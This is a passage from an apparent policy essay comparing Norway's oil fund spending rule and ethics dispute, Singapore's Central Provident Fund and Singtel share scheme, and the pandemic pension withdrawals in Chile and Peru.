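The drop from 13.2% to 12.6% of the mainland economy is mostly due to Statistics Norway raising its estimates of mainland GDP in the meantime. On the new figures, spending was 11.6% in 2025. The fall from 2.8% to 2.7% of the fund is largely due to the market. The fund started 2026 at NOK 21,268 billion, not the NOK 20,500 billion assumed in the proposal, and the Norwegian government (2026) explained in its revised budget that this higher starting value lowered the percentage.

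After inflation, spending in the 2026 proposal was 32% higher than in 2024. The fund had grown by about 30% before inflation over the same two years, so spending as a share of the fund barely changed. Part of the increase went to Ukraine, for which the government budgeted NOK 85 billion in 2026. When the government added NOK 50 billion to that support, Stoltenberg, by then finance minister, argued that it would not affect Norway's economy because the money would be spent abroad, NewsinEnglish.no reported. That answers the worry about inflation in Norway, but the spending still reduces the fund as much as spending the same amount at home would.

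If the government spends a constant share of the fund each year, that spending grows relative to the mainland economy whenever the fund does. In the 2026 proposal, the fund was about 4.6 times the trend output of the mainland economy, and 2.8% of the fund came to 13.1% of that output. If the fund doubled relative to the economy, the same 2.8% would come to about 26%.

In 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) criticized the guideline because it lets spending rise with the market. After a few good years on the stock exchange, a government can expand permanent programs without breaking the limit. The exchange rate also raises or lowers the limit, because the fund holds foreign assets and the budget is in kroner. In 2025 a stronger krone reduced the fund's value by NOK 1,155 billion without changing what the fund could buy abroad. At 3%, that alone lowered the limit by about NOK 35 billion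 a year.

The government accepts much of the diagnosis. The finance ministry wrote in its 2026 budget documents that public finances had become more vulnerable to a lasting fall in the fund, which now pays for more than a quarter of the budget. The government plans to spend well below 3% of the fund in normal years and to adjust slowly after a fall. It kept the 3% rule but said it might be useful to study other ways of applying it when the fund's value changes sharply.

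### What a crash would do

Suppose the fund fell by 30%, from the NOK 20,500 billion assumed in the 2026 proposal to NOK 14,350 billion, and the government kept spending NOK 579.4 billion from it. That spending would go from 2.8% to 4.0% of the fund's value, even though no politician had voted to increase it. To get back to 3%, the government would have to cut it by NOK 149 billion, to about NOK 430 billion. The cut would equal about 7% of all non-oil spending in the budget.

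Spread over five years, the adjustment would require cuts or tax increases of about NOK 30 billion each year. With no adjustment, no new oil money and a 3% return after inflation, the fund would shrink to about NOK 12,600 billion in ten years, and the same spending would then be 4.6% of it. Oil deposits of NOK 149 billion a year would stop the decline. That is well below the deposits of recent years, so Norway could probably withstand such a crash while its oil revenue lasts.

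A 30% fall is severe but possible for a fund with 70% of its money in shares. In 2025 the fund's value fell from more than NOK 20,000 billion in February to just under NOK 18,000 billion in April, then recovered over the summer.

### The budget for 2027

In October 2026 the Labour government proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). This was NOK 4.9 billion more than in 2026 after inflation, and the government expected the increase to have no net effect on the pace of the economy.

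Labour has no majority and had to negotiate. On November 25 it presented a deal with the Socialist Left, the Centre Party and Red, which is to the left of the other two. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports that the deal added NOK 7.4 billion of fund money to the budget. The deal included cheaper diesel, monthly public transport passes for NOK 499 in every county, and NOK 1.9 billion for dental care. The parties also halved a planned cut in social security contributions, which kept almost NOK 2.5 billion in revenue.

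The deal would bring fund spending to about NOK 616 billion. The 3% limit would have allowed about NOK 675 billion, so the parties left almost NOK 60 billion unused while negotiating over much smaller sums. This is better evidence of restraint than staying within the limit, because all four parties had things they wanted to fund and they had the votes to take more.

### The dispute over what the fund owns

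The parties have found it harder to agree on what the fund invests in than on how much of it to spend. The finance ministry's ethical guidelines bar the fund from investing in companies that make certain products, such as nuclear weapons, and allow it to drop companies for their conduct, including serious harm to people in war. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to exclude, and Norges Bank made the decision.

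In August 2025 critics in Norway attacked the fund for owning shares in Israeli companies involved in the war in Gaza. Norges Bank sold those stakes and later others, including its stake in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery. The Caterpillar sale angered several Republican lawmakers in the United States, according to GMT8 Press. American securities make up slightly more than half of the fund's benchmark, so the US government has ample means to retaliate. In January 2026 a panel advising the finance ministry warned that political conflict could expose the fund to higher taxes, regulatory interference or confiscation abroad.

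In February 2026, Ida Wolden Bache, the central bank governor, said some practices might build confidence in the fund at home while "weakening its position and investment opportunities abroad" (quoted in Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*).

By then Stoltenberg, with the backing of the Storting, had suspended new ethical exclusions. He had concluded that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies, and on October 23, 2025 he told the Storting that the framework needed a review. On November 4 the Storting passed a resolution asking for one. Three days later the ministry appointed a commission and adopted temporary guidelines. Under the guidelines, the Council on Ethics still monitors companies but can only refer them to Norges Bank. The bank may then use its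 position as a shareholder to press them to change.

The Socialist Left tried to use that autumn's budget negotiations to make the fund sell its Israeli holdings. It won NOK 1 billion in aid for Gaza, but its leader, Kirsti Bergstø, acknowledged that it had failed to force the sale, according to The Local's *Cheaper transport and dental care* (2025). The episode shows one way control of the fund could become partisan. A minority government needs votes for its budget every year, and a small party can ask for changes to the portfolio in return. This time Labour offered budget money but did not agree to change the portfolio.

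The commission, chaired by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report on October 15, 2026 (Norwegian government, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, 2026). It proposed that Norges Bank should normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The Council on Ethics would still assess companies, but Norges Bank would choose the measure without a recommendation from the council. The fund would also be allowed to buy shares in nuclear weapons makers based in recognized nuclear states allied with Norway (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). The commission thought extensive exclusions could reduce long-term returns, so its proposal would let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases (Tveitdal, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026).

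The nuclear proposal immediately split the parties. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (NewsinEnglish.no, 2026) reported that the Greens' Oda Indgaard called it "completely crazy" and that the Socialist Left and the leader of Labour's youth wing also objected. The Conservatives called the report a good starting point. Only the Progress Party was positive, and its spokesman Hans Andreas Limi said that the fund should not be an instrument of foreign policy. But a rule that admits weapons makers only from allied countries is also a foreign-policy test, as is a ban on the suppliers of Norway's own defense.

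After a public consultation, the government will put its proposal to the Storting. The Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO, 2026) says Stoltenberg has told it that the framework from 2027 will be based on UN and OECD standards for responsible business. In early December 2026, the temporary guidelines still applied.

The dispute has cost the fund little of its capital, and nobody involved has proposed spending more of it. But because the state depends on the fund, it has more to lose from a principled decision. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, Tollersrud (2026) asks whether a welfare state that relies on the fund's returns can still keep strict ethical standards. This dependence also makes Norway more sensitive to threats from the countries where it invests, a danger an oil fund invested at home would not face.

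### Why the parties have held back

The usual explanation is consensus. Finance ministers from five parties, ranging from the Socialist Left to the Progress Party, have followed the guideline. The Progress Party had opposed it and campaigned for years to spend more oil money at home, but after taking the finance ministry in 2013 it kept the rule and then helped lower the limit to 3%. Coalitions and minority governments may have helped, since a party that abandons the limit may not control how later governments use the precedent.

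The consensus has also been easy to maintain. In 2001 the fund held about NOK 600 billion, and 4% of that was NOK 24 billion. By the 2027 budget, 3% of the fund was worth about 28 times as much, without adjusting for inflation. The parties had promised to spend only a share of the fund, but because the fund kept growing, for most of the period they could obey the rule and still increase spending nearly every year. Levinson and Sachs's warning about policies that last because most people still want them applies here.

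Transparency makes the limit easier to enforce. The government publishes the percentage with every budget, newspapers put the amount in their headlines, and Norges Bank discloses the fund's holdings. A party that wanted to exceed 3% in a normal year would have to defend that in public. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) describes openness as important to the confidence of the Storting and the public. The drawback is that journalists and campaigners can also look up every controversial company the fund owns, which is how the dispute over Israel began.

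Norway also had strong institutions long before it found oil. Its constitution dates from 1814, its central bank from 1816 and its parliamentary system from 1884, while the first large oil discovery came in 1969. Norwegians also report unusually high trust in their government and in each other, which may make them more willing to leave money for later governments to manage. A country that copied the fund's rules but lacked these institutions and this trust might get different results.

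These foundations cannot be the whole explanation, because Norway already had them in the 1970s, when its governments borrowed heavily against future oil income to protect jobs during a world recession. With that experience behind them, politicians declined in 1983 to trust their successors with a savings fund. By 2001, Norway had a fund with only one route for money to enter and one for it to leave, and a number voters could use to judge each budget. The timing suggests that this design helped, but politicians had also learned from experience, and one country's history is not enough to separate the two effects.

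The size of Norway's petroleum revenue matters at least as much. In 2024 the state received NOK 702 billion from petroleum and transferred NOK 347 billion to the budget, so it could finance a generous welfare state and still save half of the money, which few governments can do. Norwegian politicians therefore do not have to choose between the fund and existing services, as Alaska's legislature did after 2014. Large revenues do not guarantee saving, however, since other oil states have spent theirs.

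That margin is narrowing. In its 2026 proposal, the government expected net petroleum revenue to fall to NOK 521 billion, while the structural deficit was NOK 579 billion. Only the one-off tax revenue and other temporary items kept the cash transfer below the inflow. Once oil revenue falls permanently below what the budget takes out, the fund will have to grow from its returns alone, and after a decade of poor returns the parties will face the spending cuts they have so far been able to avoid.

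## How Singapore kept compulsory savings accounts locked

Singapore's Central Provident Fund (CPF) is a system of compulsory saving from wages. Employers and workers pay into accounts in the worker's name, and before age 55 the worker can use the money only for approved purposes, such as buying a home. The British colonial government started the fund in 1955, and the People's Action Party (PAP) has run it since coming to power in 1959. The PAP has not taken the balances, and unlike the legislatures of Chile and Peru, it has not let members empty their accounts early. But it has repeatedly changed when members may withdraw their money and how much they must leave in.

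Because contributions come from wages, the fund spreads ownership only among people who earn. For most employees aged 55 or under, 20% of pay is deducted from wages and the employer adds another 17%, for a total of S$1,480 on a monthly wage of S$4,000 (Singapore dollars). Since January 2026, contributions have applied only to the first S$8,000 of monthly wages. Self-employed people have to contribute only for medical costs, foreign workers do not take part, and someone who has spent decades caring for relatives may have almost nothing saved. Alaska's dividend, by contrast, does not vary with age or earnings.

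### Who bears the risk and who keeps the surplus

A working member has an Ordinary Account that can pay for housing, a Special Account for retirement, and a MediSave account for medical bills. At 55 the member also gets a Retirement Account. The government sets each account's interest rate by formula, with a minimum. Yasmine (2026) explains in *4% interest rate floor for CPF Special, MediSave, Retirement accounts extended* that the Ordinary Account rate follows deposit rates at the main local banks but is at least 2.5%. The rate on the other accounts follows the yield on ten-year government bonds plus one percentage point, and is at least 4%. The banks' average rate was 0.32% in mid-2026, so most of the interest on Ordinary Accounts was due to the minimum.

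SmartWealth's *CPF Interest Rates 2026* (2026) notes that the 2.5% minimum interest rate is written into law, while the 4% minimum is a temporary promise that the government has renewed repeatedly since 2008. In September 2026, the government extended that promise to the end of 2027.

Members under 55 also earn an extra percentage point on their first S$60,000, of which at most S$20,000 may be in the Ordinary Account. A member with S$20,000 there and S$40,000 in the other accounts earns S$2,700 a year, or 4.5%. The S$60,000 cap has not changed since 2008. In April 2026, the government answered a question from an opposition member of parliament by saying it had no plans to raise the cap, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt rejects linking CPF interest cap to Full Retirement Sum* (2026). Inflation therefore reduces the real value of this benefit a little each year without a vote to cut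 it.

The CPF Board, which runs the fund, lends members' savings to the government by buying special government securities, which are non-tradable bonds that pay the same interest as members' accounts. The government pools this money with budget surpluses and the proceeds of land sales. The central bank converts the pool into foreign assets, and the long-term part goes to GIC, a state-owned fund manager. The Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Is our CPF money safe* explains that a 1992 law forbids the government to spend what it borrows this way. The government does not tell GIC which part of the money came from CPF members.

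Members therefore have a claim on the government, not on GIC's portfolio. The table shows what happens in three different years to a member who has S$10,000 in the Special Account and earns the basic 4%.

| Return on the state's investments | Interest to the member | Gain or loss to the government |
|---|---|---|
| +7% | S$400 | +S$300 |
| +2% | S$400 | −S$200 |
| −20% | S$400 | −S$2,400 |

The government expects to earn more on its investments over long periods than it owes members. If its investments earned 6% a year for 20 years, the S$10,000 would grow to about S$32,100. The member would receive S$21,900 and the state would keep the remaining S$10,200.

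Critics see this as a hidden tax on savers. The Ministry of Finance replies that the state can take long-term risks only because its assets far exceed its debts. A separate fund for CPF savings, without that surplus, would have to invest cautiously to be sure it could pay the guaranteed interest, and would earn less. GIC lost money in the 2008 financial crisis and its returns stayed low for five years, while members continued to receive interest. Because the state bears this risk, it has a good reason to keep the reward, but that does not explain why a 25-year-old who could wait out a crash should have to accept the guarantee.

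Members can already invest Ordinary Account savings above S$20,000 and Special Account savings above S$40,000 themselves. In the five years to 2025, 65% of those who invested Ordinary Account money beat the 2.5% they would otherwise have earned, and 16% lost money, according to *More hit CPF retirement targets at 55* (Chor, 2026). The board plans to add a simpler, low-cost investment scheme in 2028. The Workers' Party, the main opposition, wants to let members invest alongside GIC.

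### What the government changed

In 1984 a committee under the health minister, Howe Yoon Chong, proposed raising the withdrawal age from 55 to 60 and eventually to 65. Singaporeans were living longer, and many risked outliving a lump sum. The proposal caused an outcry and the government dropped it. At the election that December, the PAP won 77 of 79 seats, but its share of the vote fell by almost 13 percentage points to just under 65%. Voters had other grievances, including a policy that favored the children of university-educated mothers in school admissions.

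The next change reduced new deposits but left existing balances as they were. In 1986, after a recession, the government cut the employer's contribution from 25% of wages to 10% to lower the cost of labor. Workers still contributed 25%, so someone earning S$1,000 a month now saved S$350 instead of S$500. Employers' contributions have since risen and fallen with the economy but have never returned to 25%.

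In 1987 the government delayed withdrawals in a less provocative way. It left the withdrawal age at 55 but required members to keep back a Minimum Sum, at first S$30,000, and to take it in monthly payments from age 60. It then raised the sum much faster than prices and gradually raised the starting age for payments to 65. The sum's successor, the Full Retirement Sum, is S$220,400 for people who turn 55 in 2026. Within about three decades, most members could not start drawing a large part of their savings until the age that Howe's committee had suggested.

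The monthly payments originally stopped when a member's own money ran out. In 2009 the government introduced CPF LIFE, which pools retirement savings into an annuity that pays for life, and it made the scheme automatic for most people turning 55 from 2013. If a member dies early, their heirs receive what remains of the money paid in, but the interest stays in the pool to support members who live longer.

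Anger at the rising Minimum Sum grew into public protest in 2014. Online critics compared CPF interest with the returns of GIC and Temasek, the state's investment company, and asked where the savings had gone. The finance ministry answered that CPF interest was not linked to GIC's returns, as Ong (2014) reported in *The Straits Times*. The ministry also denies that Temasek manages any CPF money. In June about 2,000 people attended a "Return Our CPF" rally at Hong Lim Park, the only place where Singaporeans may protest outdoors without a police permit.

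One of the speakers, the blogger Roy Ngerng, had written a post that compared the handling of CPF savings to a criminal case against church leaders. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong sued him for defamation. Ngerng apologized and withdrew the post, but the High Court found that it had accused Lee of misappropriating CPF savings. In 2015 the court ordered Ngerng to pay S$150,000 in damages. The public hospital where he worked had dismissed him days after the rally, citing his conduct and his use of working time.

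The government also made concessions. After an advisory panel reported, the government introduced a Basic Retirement Sum, half the Full Retirement Sum, for members who own a home, and let members withdraw part of their retirement savings as a lump sum at 65. Since 2016 it has paid older members more interest on their first S$30,000. The PAP's share of the vote rose to almost 70% at the 2015 election, so any remaining anger did not turn most voters against it.

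In January 2025 the board closed the Special Accounts of members aged 55 and over. It moved the money to their Retirement Accounts up to the full sum, and put the rest in their Ordinary Accounts. Chor reports the official reason, which was that money members can withdraw at any time should not earn a long-term rate. A member with S$100,000 above the full sum kept the money but earned S$2,500 a year on it instead of S$4,000. The member could get the higher rate back by moving the money into the Retirement Account, up to a higher limit, and giving up the right to withdraw it.

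| Feature | Earlier terms | Terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | In the member's name | In the member's name |
| Guarantee | Government backs capital and minimum interest | Government backs capital and minimum interest |
| Employer's contribution | 25% of wages in 1985 | 17% for most workers |
| Withdrawal at 55 | All savings outside MediSave, before 1987 | Savings above the retirement sum, or up to S$5,000 |
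| Start of monthly payments | Age 60 in 1987 | Age 65 |
| Length of monthly payments | Until the member's money ran out | For life, for most members |
| Minimum interest after 55 on Special Account savings above the full sum | 4% until 2025 | 2.5%, in the Ordinary Account |

Many members now lock up more of their savings than they have to. In 2025 about 499,000 members made voluntary top-ups totaling S$10.4 billion, more than double the year before, while members aged 55 and over withdrew a record S$8.6 billion. The top-ups include transfers between CPF accounts as well as new cash, so the fund did not necessarily take in more than it paid out. Still, the top-ups suggest that these members trust the system, since people do not usually tie up money for life if they expect the government to raid it.

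Better-off members are the ones with spare money to lock up. Of the 41,000 active members who turned 55 in 2025, about 27% had not set aside the required sum. This figure excludes people without recent contributions, so the share of all Singaporeans who fall short is probably larger. Monthly retirement payments averaged about S$647 per recipient.

### The lock on past reserves

The guarantee depends on the state's ability to honour it. Singapore's constitution protects the state's past reserves, which are the net assets built up before the current government's term of office. Since 1991, the government has needed the approval of the directly elected president to spend them. Parliament can override a refusal by a two-thirds vote, but only if the president has gone against the advice of a council of advisers.

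These reserves are the state's assets minus its debts, including its debt to the CPF Board, so they legally exclude CPF savings. The lock protects the surplus that lets the government pay members after bad years. A separate clause lets the president block a law that would change the board's powers to invest members' money. The constitution does not protect the withdrawal age or the retirement sums, which the government has changed through ordinary laws and regulations.

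A second rule lets the government put up to 50% of the expected long-term real return on its net invested assets into each year's budget. This contribution now pays for about a fifth of public spending. Norway's limit is the whole expected return. If Singapore expected a 4% return after inflation and spent half of it, the reserves would grow by 2% a year and double in about 35 years without new deposits. CPF Board's *Why aren't GIC's returns fully passed through to CPF members* describes this contribution as one way citizens benefit from GIC. However, they benefit as taxpayers and users of public services, not in proportion to their savings.

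Presidents have agreed to every request to draw on past reserves. The government used about S$4 billion in the 2009 recession and later put it back. During the pandemic it used roughly S$40 billion to support wages, businesses and households. That spending helps explain why the CPF accounts stayed locked in 2020 and 2021, when Chile and Peru let people withdraw from their pension accounts, because Singapore could send people cash from the reserves instead.

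The president's check is hard for outsiders to judge, because the government does not publish the total size of the reserves, and GIC reports average returns over long periods but not for single years. Giam, an opposition member of parliament, asked for GIC's returns after CPF interest in each of the previous 20 years (*Investment of CPF monies by GIC*, 2014). Even a president can have trouble getting figures. Ong Teng Cheong, the first directly elected president, said in 1999 that officials had told him it would take 56 man-years to value the state's land and buildings.

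### The discounted Singapore Telecom shares

In November 1993 the government also listed the state-owned Singapore Telecom, now Singtel, on the stock exchange and let CPF members use their savings to buy discounted shares at S$1.90 each. Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong wanted to make Singapore "a share-owning society". According to the National Library Board (2011), the company's 15.25 billion shares were worth S$60 billion at its debut, or about S$3.93 each, so a member who sold at once could have doubled their money.

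Two rules discouraged this. The first was a loyalty bonus. According to Singtel's share history, buyers received free shares on November 1 in 1994, 1995, 1997 and 1999, each time equal to 10% of the original shares they still held. Someone who bought 600 shares for S$1,140 and kept them all had 840 by the last date, at a cost of about S$1.36 each. Goh put the full discount at 45%, part of which buyers received only if they kept their shares.

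Under the second rule, the proceeds from a sale went back into the member's Ordinary Account and could not be withdrawn in cash until the member met the usual CPF withdrawal conditions, as the CPF Board's *Special Discounted Shares Scheme* sets out. A Singaporean short of money therefore had little reason to sell, whereas Russians could sell their privatization vouchers for cash at once.

More than 1.4 million Singaporeans, close to half the population, bought shares in 1993. The government sold a second batch of discounted shares in 1996, at S$2.50 each, with similar loyalty bonuses. By early 2026 about 615,000 people still held discounted shares through the CPF, equal to 44% of the number who bought in 1993. This percentage is an inexact measure of loyalty because some holders had bought only in 1996, while some earlier buyers had died or had moved their shares to private accounts after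 setting aside their retirement sum.

Those who kept their Singtel shares did well. According to the CPF Board's *Singtel Group initiates exercise to transfer Singtel Special Discounted Shares* (2026), the median holder had paid about S$2,000 and in April 2026 had 1,360 shares worth S$6,800, after collecting around S$5,000 in dividends. The Workers' Party politician Louis Chua pointed out in *Speech by Louis Chua On CPF (Amendment) Bill* (2026) that the same S$2,000 would have grown to about S$4,500 in an Ordinary Account at 2.5%. The shareholders' gains depended on how one company performed, which they could not have known when they bought.

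In 2026 the government wound up the scheme. From April 8 it let holders take sale proceeds in cash without meeting the withdrawal conditions. Dash (2026) told Parliament in *Round Up Speech at CPF (Amendment) Bill 2026* that 83,000 holders had sold by the end of April, and about nine in ten of them took cash. On November 21 the CPF Board transferred the remaining shares to accounts in the holders' own names. Lim (2026) reports in *Around two-thirds of Singtel SDS holders choose to hold their shares* that 209,000 people, or 34% of holders, had sold by then. The other 406,000 kept 477 million shares.

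A third of the holders thus sold within about seven months of being able to take cash, after keeping their shares for decades. The letters that the board sent to every holder may have prompted some of these sales by reminding people of shares they had forgotten. The holders were also all over 50, an age at which many people start to spend their savings. Still, the timing suggests that the lock on the proceeds was a major reason people had not sold since the last loyalty shares in 2002. The other two-thirds kept their shares even when they could take cash.

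Many people held shares, but together they owned only a small part of Singtel. The 1993 sale covered 11% of the company, and Temasek kept the rest. Temasek's stake was about 82% after the 1996 sale and still 49.8% in 2019. By 2026, the 615,000 holders together owned less than 5% (Dash, 2026, *Speech at Second Reading of CPF (Amendment) Bill 2026*). Insiders and wealthy investors could not take control of Singtel by buying citizens' shares, because the state had never given up control.

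The government never repeated the offer. Goh had also spoken of listing the port, the metro, and the electricity and gas business. Of these, only the metro operator listed, without discounted shares for CPF members, and Temasek later bought it back. Dash told Parliament that the scheme belonged to its time and that there were no plans to extend it. People too young to buy in 1996 therefore have no such stake, and Chua has proposed giving every newborn a small share in a diversified portfolio instead.

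### Sound design or a dominant party

Supporters of the CPF credit its design. Members have balances in their own names at guaranteed rates, so a market crash does not lead them to demand their money back. They can also use their savings to buy a home, which reduces the pressure for early withdrawal, although some retire with a valuable apartment and little cash. *CPF maintains A grade in global ranking of pension systems* (Chor, 2026) reports that the fund received an A for the second year running in an index of 55 retirement systems, scoring 82 points compared with 85.8 for the top-ranked Netherlands. But the index rates the pensions a system delivers, its finances and its governance. It does not test whether the system can withstand a government that wants the money.

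Skeptics attribute the fund's stability to the PAP, which has governed without interruption and won 87 of 97 seats in 2025. The party has always had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so the lock on the reserves restrains it less than it would restrain a successor with a narrow majority. This difference was partly intended. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, suggested a president with a veto in 1984 because he feared that an irresponsible party might win power and spend the reserves. The PAP's dominance also allowed it to raise the retirement sum year after year, which a government with a thin majority might not have dared to do. The suit against Ngerng probably made other critics more careful.

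The skeptics' account does not explain all the evidence. The PAP dropped the 1984 proposal and made concessions after 2014, so it did respond to voters, even though it had no realistic prospect of losing office. The main opposition, the Workers' Party, does not want to dismantle the fund either. It supported the 2026 law on the Singtel shares and has campaigned for earlier monthly payments and better returns, which would change the terms but keep compulsory saving. Both readings may therefore be partly right, in that the fund's design gave most members reasons to accept it and the PAP's hold on power let it tighten the rules when they objected. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no rival has come to power promising to unlock the accounts.

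## How personal pension accounts were emptied in Chile and Peru and taken back in Hungary

Personal title to pension savings did not protect them from the legislature in Chile, Peru or Hungary. Chile allowed three rounds of early withdrawals in 2020 and 2021, and Peru has allowed eight since 2020. Hungary took the savings for the treasury through a 2010 law that led 97% of members to give up their accounts to the state.

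### The three Chilean withdrawals

Since 1981, Chilean employees have had to pay 10% of their wages into individual accounts, which private firms invest for profit. Before the pandemic the accounts held more than $200 billion, over 80% of the country's yearly output, and members could not withdraw the money before retirement.

In Chile only the president may propose ordinary laws on social security, and President Sebastián Piñera, a conservative, opposed pension withdrawals. Opposition legislators therefore drafted the first withdrawal as a temporary constitutional amendment, which they could propose themselves but which needed three-fifths of each house. On July 14, 2020, Piñera tried to avert the vote by offering the middle class bonuses, rent relief and cheap loans. The next day the Chamber of Deputies passed the amendment with 95 votes, 13 of them from his own coalition, according to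 BioBioChile's *Piñera administration suffers heavy defeat as House backs pension withdrawal bill* (2020).

The amendment needed 26 votes in the Senate and got 29, including five from the governing coalition, Pressenza reported. The Chamber's final vote was 116 to 18, according to AFP. Piñera then enacted the amendment. He could have vetoed it or gone to the Constitutional Tribunal, but the public supported it so strongly that LatinNews' *Piñera’s coalition crumbles as defiant congress backs pension changes* (2020) called either course "politically incendiary".

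When congress prepared a second withdrawal that autumn, the government proposed its own version, which taxed high earners on what they took out. In April 2021 Piñera asked the tribunal to block the third withdrawal, but it declined to hear the case. By late October 2021 the fund managers had paid out $48.6 billion, according to AdPrensa's *Retiros de fondos superan los 27 millones de operaciones pagos*. That was about a quarter of what the accounts had held before the pandemic.

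### A rule that emptied the smallest accounts

Politicians described each round as a 10% withdrawal, but the law also set a minimum and maximum limit. A member could withdraw 10% of the balance or about $1,400, whichever was greater, up to about $6,200. Members with less than about $1,400 could withdraw their whole balance. The table applies the rule three times, leaving out investment returns and new contributions.

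| Balance before the first round | Most a member could withdraw | Share of the balance |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $4,000 | 100% |
| $14,000 | $4,200 | 30% |
| $50,000 | $13,550 | 27% |
| $100,000 | $18,600 | 19% |

A flat 10% limit on each withdrawal would have left every member with at least 73% of their savings. The floor made the first payment large enough to help poor households, but it also let them empty their accounts.

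Most people withdrew all they were allowed to. Fuentes, Mitchell and Villatoro (2023), in *Early pension withdrawals in Chile during the pandemic*, analyzed the regulator's records on nearly nine million members. Two-thirds withdrew money in all three rounds, and only 3% never did. About 4.2 million people ended up with no pension savings. Women made up 60% of those who emptied their accounts in the first round, but 44% of those who withdrew and had money left. Those who emptied their accounts were ten years younger on average and had started with about $500, compared with almost $19,000 for those who had money left.

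Many of these people have since started saving again. In late 2024 about 1.2 million accounts were still empty, according to *Informe Previsional Económico N°131* (2024) from AAFP, the fund managers' association. They included the accounts of 291,000 women aged 45 to 60, roughly three times the number of men of that age. Chilean women can retire at 60, so these women have little time to rebuild a pension.

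### What the withdrawals did to pensions and prices

In *The Chilean pension withdrawals and the 2025 reform*, Inzunza and Madeira matched withdrawal records to a 2021 survey of household finances and simulated each worker's career until retirement. They estimate that the withdrawals cut the pensions people funded themselves by about 21% on average. The poorest fifth of households withdrew 42% of their balances and the richest fifth 26%.

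In 2022 Chile introduced a state pension of about $265 a month for nearly all retirees, which reduces the estimated loss of total retirement income to about 8%. An earlier simulation by Madeira, *The effect of Covid pension withdrawals and the Universal Guaranteed Pension*, put the loss at 27.9% for self-funded pensions and 6.2% for total retirement income. *The Impact of Covid 19 on Pensions due to Early Withdrawals* (2022), in which actuaries used an Inter-American Development Bank model, found larger losses of self-funded pensions, about 31% for men and 37% for women. The estimates depend heavily on how much people will work and contribute over the coming decades.

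A large percentage loss can also be a small amount of money for people who had saved very little. Fuentes and colleagues project that the withdrawals cut the self-funded pensions of men aged 55 to 65 with the patchiest contribution records by 71%, from 15% of the poverty line to 4%. These men would have depended on the state even without the withdrawals. For men of the same age with typical records, the projected loss was 25%, from 87% of the poverty line to 65%.

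Taxpayers will bear much of the cost. Before the 2025 reform, Inzunza and Madeira estimated the extra public spending on pensions at 15.8% of pre-pandemic GDP, or 79% of the total members had withdrawn.

Chile's central bank found that households spent the withdrawn money on durable goods, emergencies, debts and housing, and left some of it in the bank. Fuentes and colleagues also found that deposits into a voluntary account, which members can draw on at any time, jumped after each round of withdrawals, so some people had moved their savings out of the locked account without spending them. Inflation reached 13% in the year to July 2022, which Fuentes and colleagues attribute partly to the boost in spending. Energy, food and raw materials had also become more expensive, so their explanation does not show how much of the inflation came from the withdrawals.

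### Why Chile stopped

A fourth withdrawal passed the Chamber in September 2021. In November it won a majority in the Senate but fell short of the three-fifths it needed, and the Chamber rejected a revised version in December. In April 2022 the Chamber voted down a fifth withdrawal, along with a narrower bill from the new left-wing president, Gabriel Boric, that would have restricted what people could spend the money on. Boric had voted for the earlier withdrawals as a deputy, but as president he had to deal with the inflation and wanted to reform pensions himself. Emergency aid had also grown and people were returning to work, which weakened the case for another round. The three-fifths rule stopped the fourth attempt in the Senate, but only after the coalition behind the withdrawals had begun to shrink.

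The pension reform that congress approved in January 2025 rebuilds the accounts by raising contributions from 10% to 16% of wages over about ten years, with employers paying the increase. Inzunza and Madeira estimate that the reform lowers the public cost of the withdrawals to 12.4% of GDP. The bill, as Chile's finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda) described it in December 2024, also raises the state pension and replaces members' choice of investment funds with funds based on their generation. The reform is an ordinary law, so a later congress could amend the constitution and open the accounts again. That would take fewer votes than in 2020, because Chile lowered the threshold for amendments from three-fifths to four-sevenths of each house in August 2022.

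### Peru's eight withdrawals

Peru had loosened its restrictions on pension withdrawals before the pandemic. Laws passed in 2016 allowed members to take out up to 95.5% of their savings at retirement instead of buying a pension, and to use a quarter of their savings earlier for a first home. During the pandemic, Peru opened the accounts to all members. The figures below come from Peru's financial regulator, the SBS (2026). Most of the withdrawal limits are set in tax units, an official amount worth S/5,350 (soles), or about $1,500, in 2025.

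| Year and measure | Most a member could withdraw | Members | Billions of soles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, two emergency decrees | S/2,000 under each | 1.9 million and 1.3 million | 5.1 |
| 2020, Law 31017 | 25% of the account, up to 3 tax units | 3.8 million | 19.6 |
| 2020, Law 31068 | 4 tax units, for the unemployed | 1.3 million | 9.0 |
| 2021, Law 31192 | 4 tax units | 3.2 million | 32.2 |
| 2022, Law 31478 | 4 tax units | 3.1 million | 22.0 |
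| 2024, Law 32002 | 4 tax units | 4.2 million | 27.3 |
| 2025, Law 32445 | 4 tax units | 4.4 million | 24.8 requested by March 2026 |

Withdrawals in Peru total about S/140 billion. A presentation to Congress, *Impacto 8vo retiro fondo de pensiones*, put the first seven at 67.3% of what the pension funds had held before the pandemic. New contributions and investment returns replaced part of the money. The funds used to be the main buyers of government bonds, but their share fell from 26.3% in 2019 to 9.3% in early 2025, which raised the government's domestic borrowing costs.

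The number of members with nothing in their accounts rose from 845,000 in December 2019 to 2.2 million in July 2025, or 22% of the total, according to the SBS's *Presentación a la Comisión de Economía, Banca, Finanzas e Inteligencia Financiera* (2025). Another 6.4 million had less than one tax unit, and only 1.5 million of about 10 million members had more. The presentation on the eighth withdrawal warned that the withdrawal would leave at least 8.6 million with nothing. In March 2026, with part of that withdrawal counted, the share of active members at zero was still 21.6%, so the warning seems to have been based on far more people taking the money than did.

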